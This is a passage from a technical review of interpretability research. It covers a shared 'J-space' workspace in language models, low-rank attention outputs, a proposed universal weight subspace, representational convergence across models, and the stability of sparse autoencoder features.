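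One could call the J-space a module if its function is "holding intermediate results for flexible use", because suppressing it impairs such use and leaves much else intact. It doesn't qualify in the narrower sense used for language or social reasoning. Whether something counts as a module therefore depends partly on how broadly one describes its function.

The J-space also fits none of the levels that Saha and colleagues compared. Dehaene and Naccache note that it has no dedicated units, since the same neurons carry its contents and everything else. A rotation wouldn't isolate it either, because the lens vectors in the middle layers together span most of the residual stream. No separate block of coordinates could therefore contain the J-space and exclude the rest. Its contents are distinguished by which few directions are active together.

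Nanda (2026), in *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, suggests why such shared directions would form. When a model processes "Michael Jordan", it retrieves "basketball" before it is clear whether later text will require it. Many other athletes' names could also trigger this retrieval, and many circuits could use the result. One consistent direction for "basketball" lets the circuits that produce the concept work with those that use it, as a standard interface does in software. A shared direction is less useful when only one circuit produces a concept and only one uses it.

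On this account, a hub and modules would complement each other. The neurons that Han and colleagues found for formal reasoning could calculate 42 and write it along a shared direction, and neurons for different tasks could read it. Nobody has shown that this happens, and Gurnee and colleagues say they have no evidence of clearly separated modules outside the J-space. A direct test would remove the neurons for one domain and check whether only that domain's concepts disappeared from the lens's output.

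It is also unclear whether the J-space is one hub or a collection of useful directions. Butlin and colleagues consider the evidence strong for a privileged set of representations but inconclusive for a unified stream in which those representations compete for space and influence each other. One of the original experiments offers weak evidence of competition. When the model had to think about two topics while copying a sentence, both appeared at the same tokens about as often as expected by chance. When it had to think about one topic and solve an arithmetic problem, the answer appeared at only 9% of the tokens where the topic did, compared with 29% expected by chance. Calculation seems to displace other contents, which would be surprising if the two had nothing in common.

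A base model trained only to predict text also has the structure, so it doesn't come only from training a model to be an assistant. Gurnee and colleagues don't know when the structure forms during text-prediction training, or what determines which information enters it.

### Beyond single tokens and beyond Claude

The lens can name only concepts that have a token of their own. It showed "blackmail" as "black" and "photosynthesis" as "phot". To get around this, Gurnee and colleagues built vectors for about 12,700 words from the average activation just before each word would appear. The new vectors worked about as well as the lens vectors for single-token concepts. Swaps with the new vectors were about as successful for longer concepts, while swaps with lens vectors failed much more often. So the J-space probably captures only part of whatever hub the model has, and its share of the variance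 could underestimate the hub's size.

A list of words also leaves out how the concepts relate. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could describe eight spiders or one spider with eight legs. Some readouts make no sense to the researchers, who haven't measured how often this happens.

Nanda, who leads a language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, worked with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia on the strongest test outside Anthropic. They reviewed an advance draft of the paper at Anthropic's request. Using only 25 passages to fit the lens, they reproduced several of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. They also fitted a lens to a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters. That lens seemed to work reasonably well, but they checked it less carefully.

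The evidence for two-step reasoning is weaker in Qwen than in Claude because, for some prompts, swapping the unspoken concept and swapping the answer worked about equally well. Nanda had considered the possibility that "France" and "Paris" share a general French direction, which the model combines with "capital city" without first working out the country. The earlier effect of swapping the country counts against this explanation in Claude, but it remains possible for those prompts in Qwen.

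The vocabulary also affects what the lens can find. Qwen has single Chinese tokens for phrases such as "what does it mean", and Nanda, Blank and Bhatia saw these tokens in the lens when a sentence was ambiguous. In one example, an unexpected line break suggested that ordinary prose was a song. Steering the model away from these tokens made it worse at working out the context. This result is preliminary, and the steering may have disrupted the model in other ways. If it holds up, the shared directions can represent what the model is about to work out, as well as results it already has. The lens would miss this with an English vocabulary that had no single token for the phrase.

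## Whether different models arrive at the same subspaces

Researchers who say that neural networks "converge" can mean three things. One network may settle into a structure during training, as Shai and colleagues' transformers did when they factored within hundreds of steps. Different networks may end up with the same *kind* of structure, as when largely the same tasks shared neurons in six language models. Or different networks may end up with the same subspaces, so that each subspace in one has a counterpart in another, which doesn't follow from their having the same kind of structure.

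The third claim is also hard to state precisely. The coordinates of the residual stream are arbitrary and two models may have different widths, so one can't compare their subspaces directly. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that one can't judge a claim of convergence until it specifies what to compare and which differences to ignore. If the comparison allows any linear map between the models, they can match regardless of what they have learned. For example, with 1,000 texts and two models with 4,096 dimensions, a linear map can usually turn one model's activations exactly into the other's. If the comparison allows only rotations, models with different widths and vocabularies will generally fail the test.

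### Narrow attention outputs

One regularity of the second type concerns what attention adds to the residual stream. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, measured how many directions these additions use. They took the spread of the activations along each principal direction, converted the spreads to shares pₖ that add up to one, and calculated the effective rank,

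exp(−Σ pₖ log pₖ).

Four directions with equal spread have an effective rank of 4. If one direction has 97% of the spread and the other three have 1% each, the effective rank is about 1.2.

The table shows this and two other measures for a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The last row gives the number of directions needed to undo 99% of the damage from deleting the activations entirely.

| Share of all directions | Attention outputs | MLP outputs | Residual stream |
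|---|---|---|---|
| Effective rank | about 60% | about 90% | about 90% |
| Spread above 1% of the largest | 74.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Needed to recover 99% of the loss | 39.1% | 95.3% | 96.9% |

Together, the attention heads in a layer have enough dimensions to fill the residual stream, but the matrix that writes their outputs into the stream compresses those outputs further. Wang and colleagues suggest that the heads' subspaces overlap. They found the same contrast in Qwen3-8B and Gemma 2 9B, and on English text, Chinese text and code.

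The narrowness of attention outputs also seems to cause a practical problem for sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Many SAE features are "dead", meaning here that they never activate in 10 million tokens. In a public set of SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, those trained on activations with a lower effective rank had more dead features. This is probably because SAE training starts from random directions, many of which lie mostly where attention outputs hardly vary. Starting from directions in which the outputs do vary reduced the number of dead features, while starting from a random subspace made training worse. Combined with a different optimiser, this starting point cut dead features from 87% to below 1% in an SAE with a million features, though the optimiser accounts for part of that drop. Wang and colleagues say the causal mechanism is still unclear.

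These results show that several separately trained models have similarly narrow subspaces. They don't show that the directions correspond across models, because the measures count directions without identifying them. The narrow subspace also isn't a module, since all of a layer's attention output passes through it.

### A few directions for many sets of weights

Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) make a much stronger claim in *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*. They examined over 1,200 models and concluded that networks with the same architecture converge to shared low-dimensional subspaces of weights (not activations), largely regardless of their task, data or starting weights.

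Their method handles one layer at a time. It stacks the layer's weight matrices from all the models, subtracts an average, and finds the directions along which the stacked weights vary most. It then keeps the first few and rebuilds each model from them:

rebuilt weights = average + (shared directions × the model's own coefficients).

The largest language-model test used 500 LoRA adapters for Mistral 7B, each trained on a different task. An adapter is a pair of small matrices whose product is added to a model's frozen weights. In every layer, 16 or fewer directions accounted for most of the variance across the 500 adapters. Adapters rebuilt from these directions worked well, including on tasks that were not used to find the directions, and storing them this way took one-nineteenth of the memory. Adapters rebuilt from the remaining directions did far worse.

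The researchers found similarly steep spectra in about 500 image models called vision transformers, 50 versions of Llama 3 8B, 177 of GPT-2, and a few of Flan-T5. They also reused the directions in several ways:

| Test | Ordinary model | Using shared directions |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild vision transformers from the collection | 94.4% | 94.1% |
| Rebuild five vision transformers from outside it | 91.3% | 87.8% |
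| Train a vision transformer on CIFAR-100 | 92.8% | 90.1% |
| Train a vision transformer to recognise flowers | 98.8% | 90.1% |
| Train RoBERTa on six language tasks (average score) | 83.7 | 84.0 |

In the two image-training tests, training changed only about 10,000 coefficients, compared with 86 million weights in ordinary training. This shows that the directions are useful, but it doesn't establish that they are universal.

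All 500 adapters modify the same Mistral model, which alone could give them similar directions. If a layer computes Wh from an input h, one training example changes W by a multiple of ghᵀ, where g is an error signal, so every row of the change is a multiple of h. Because the adapters all start from the same base model, if its activations vary mainly along a few directions, the changes will too, even for unrelated tasks. The poor results from leftover directions don't rule this out, because the method puts as much of the variance as possible into the directions it keeps.

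The 50 Llama models are also fine-tuned versions of existing models. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only a little, and 50 identical copies of one model would share their directions perfectly. The method subtracts an average, but this leaves most of the common base in place because the average is one number per coordinate, taken across all rows as well as all models. Kaushik and colleagues used whatever vision transformers were publicly available, so many of these may descend from the same few pretrained models.

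Models trained from scratch are a better test. The researchers trained nine image networks (ResNet-50) from random weights on different data sets, then rebuilt five of them, each using directions found in the other eight. The original networks had an average accuracy of 81.0%. The rebuilt ones averaged 77.9% when the directions kept 80% of the variance, and 80.9% when they kept 95%. But the shared directions describe only the small grids of weights that slide over an image. A 3 × 3 grid has nine numbers, so it has at most nine directions, and a 1 × 1 grid has only one number, so it can't be compressed. The experiment shows that image filters have similar shapes in different networks, which is much less surprising than a shared arrangement of thousands of channels would be. In another test, with 20 networks that each generate one 3D shape, each rebuilt network had contributed to the directions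 used to rebuild it.

The language-model results therefore cannot show whether the models converged on the same subspaces or share them because they started from the same weights. A suitable test would use many language models pretrained from different random weights, which this study did not have.

Even a universal weight subspace would not be a module, because 500 tasks sharing the same 16 directions is closer to the opposite of each task having its own. The study didn't test whether different skills depend on different directions among the 16.

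### Agreement about what is similar

Models trained independently don't share a coordinate system, so researchers usually give them the same inputs and compare how each model's representations of those inputs relate to one another. This approach became prominent in 2024, when Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis. The hypothesis is that as models become more capable, they converge towards a shared statistical representation of the world, even if they differ in architecture, training data, and whether they process text or images.

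The main evidence for convergence was overlap between nearest neighbours. Researchers take a text, find the ten texts with the most similar activations in each model, and count how many appear on both lists. This needs no map between the two models' activation spaces. Better models tended to share more neighbours. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but finds no consensus on what models are converging to.

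Some of the agreement between models may come from how similarity is measured. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that deeper and wider networks can get higher similarity scores just because of their size. When they corrected for this by comparing each score with scores from shuffled data, the trend towards convergence largely disappeared for measures of overall geometry. Neighbour overlap remained, but the distances between neighbours didn't match. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that these measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast between their results is hard to interpret.

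The correction is now in dispute. Researchers often report the best score over all pairs of layers from two models. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs and two 48-layer models have 2,304, so the larger models have more chances to score high by luck. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show that correcting this maximum can itself remove the trend in overall geometry, and they consider global convergence an open question.

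An untrained model is another useful control. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters using centered kernel alignment (CKA), which equals 1 when two sets of activations match up to rotation and scale. Randomly initialised models scored 0.864, while trained ones scored only 0.612. The paper concludes that training makes representations more different, and that the remaining similarity comes from shared architecture and the statistics of text. The scores don't establish the second conclusion. Untrained transformers may resemble each other because their activations mostly reflect which tokens are present, and training could remove that similarity while adding a smaller one based on meaning. Still, the result shows that a high CKA score isn't evidence of shared learning without an untrained control.

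Neighbour overlap is also too weak a test for shared subspaces. If one network represented beliefs about two hidden sources in the factored form and another in the joint form, they would still have many of the same nearest neighbours, because a small change in the beliefs produces a small change in either form, but only the first would have a separate direction for each source.

### Features that survive a new seed

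Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can be used to compare models in more detail, feature by feature. But before asking whether two models share features, one needs to know whether two SAEs trained on the *same* model learn the same features.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed for their starting weights. They matched features one to one and counted a pair as shared if both the encoder and decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on an MLP block of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of them. SAEs with about 33,000 features, trained on the much smaller Pythia 160M, shared 42%. Larger SAEs overlapped less. Many of the unshared features had good explanations, so a good explanation of a feature doesn't mean it would appear in another run.

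Overlap also depends on the type of SAE. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with the older L1 penalty than with TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features per token. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) measured consistency in two ways on GPT-2 Small. Among five types of SAE with about 32 active features, MP-SAE scored lowest on one measure (0.64) and second highest on the other (0.87).

To study the features that fail to reappear, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% in at most 5%. The stable features often represented phrases, grammatical roles or broader meanings, while the unstable ones tended to respond to rare word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. Deleting unstable features harmed the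 model's predictions much less than deleting stable ones, even when the researchers deleted four times as many to make up for their rarity.

The unstable features lay mostly in a smaller part of activation space, and the main directions of that part were nearly the same from run to run. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data in 32 dimensions, where 80 features pointed in general directions and 20 shared a plane. The SAEs found the 80 reliably, but each of the 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs, because a plane shared by so many features can be divided up in many ways. A subspace can therefore be reproducible when its individual features aren't, which is a reason to compare models by subspaces. In GPT-2, though, the effective rank of the unstable set was about 60% of the available dimensions, so the subspace was not narrow.

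A control experiment supports the measure. In SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, although automated descriptions of the features could still score well.

### A common core of features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, offer a theory of why some features are stable. They assume that a model's representation of a text is a sum of at most K "atomic" features, drawn from a much larger stock. They prove that a sufficiently good SAE with room for m features will recover atom i if

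pᵢ ≥ C × (total frequency of all atoms after the m-th most common),

where pᵢ is how often the atom is active and C is a constant. The most common atoms should therefore appear first and stay as the SAE grows. The guarantee is weak. If an atom's frequency falls with the square of its rank, an SAE four times as large is guaranteed to recover only about twice as many atoms. In simulations, SAEs recovered far more than that.

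The proof also assumes that no two atoms always occur together. A small SAE might otherwise merge them, and Peng and colleagues found examples of this. One feature in a 4,096-feature SAE responded to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the *Transformers* films. The largest SAE had separate features for these.

They tested the theory on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector: Google's gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on vectors from 90 million texts. In the SAEs with 4,096 features, 72.6% of directions for the Gemini model and 69.4% for the Nemotron model had a match in all five larger SAEs. More common features were more likely to persist. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions, compared with a median of 1% for principal directions, so the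 overlap doesn't come only from similar data.

This result and Paulo and Belrose's can both hold, although they seem to conflict. Seventy percent of 4,096 is about 2,900 features, or 2% of the largest SAE. A small set of common features could be stable while many rare ones depend on the seed. The settings also differ, and a vector for a whole text may be easier to divide into topics than the activation for one token. Peng and colleagues suggest testing the residual stream next.

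They also compared the two embedding models. Of the 131,072 features in each of the largest SAEs, about 11,000 (8%) had a counterpart in the other model whose activity correlated at 0.7 or more across texts. At a threshold of 0.5, 27,000 did. The matched features include ones for trade tariffs, comments in source code and a group of plants called milkvetch. This is good evidence that models from different developers have features for many of the same topics. The 8% figure probably understates the agreement, because even SAEs trained on the same model with different seeds would miss some matches.

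But these pairs match in *when* they are active. Two models could both have features for tariffs and for milkvetch, but one could place them in orthogonal subspaces and the other in overlapping ones. Matching features are a step towards matching subspaces, but the relations between the features would have to match as well.

### The same modules in separate models

None of these studies shows that separately pretrained language models contain the same modules. The studies of attention outputs compare how many directions models use, those of weights mostly compare related models, and those of neighbours and features compare what models distinguish. None of them removes corresponding parts from two models to check whether both lose the same skill.

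Testing whether two unrelated models share subspaces looks feasible. Researchers could fit a linear map from Qwen2.5-1.5B to an unrelated model on a large sample of ordinary text, then use it to map the separate subspaces that Huang and Hahn found for recalling and copying facts into the second model. If patching the mapped recall subspace affected only recall, and patching the mapped copying subspace affected only copying, the models would share these two subspaces in a useful sense. Repeating the test with random subspaces of the same size, and with a map fitted to an untrained model, would show how much of the effect comes from the method.
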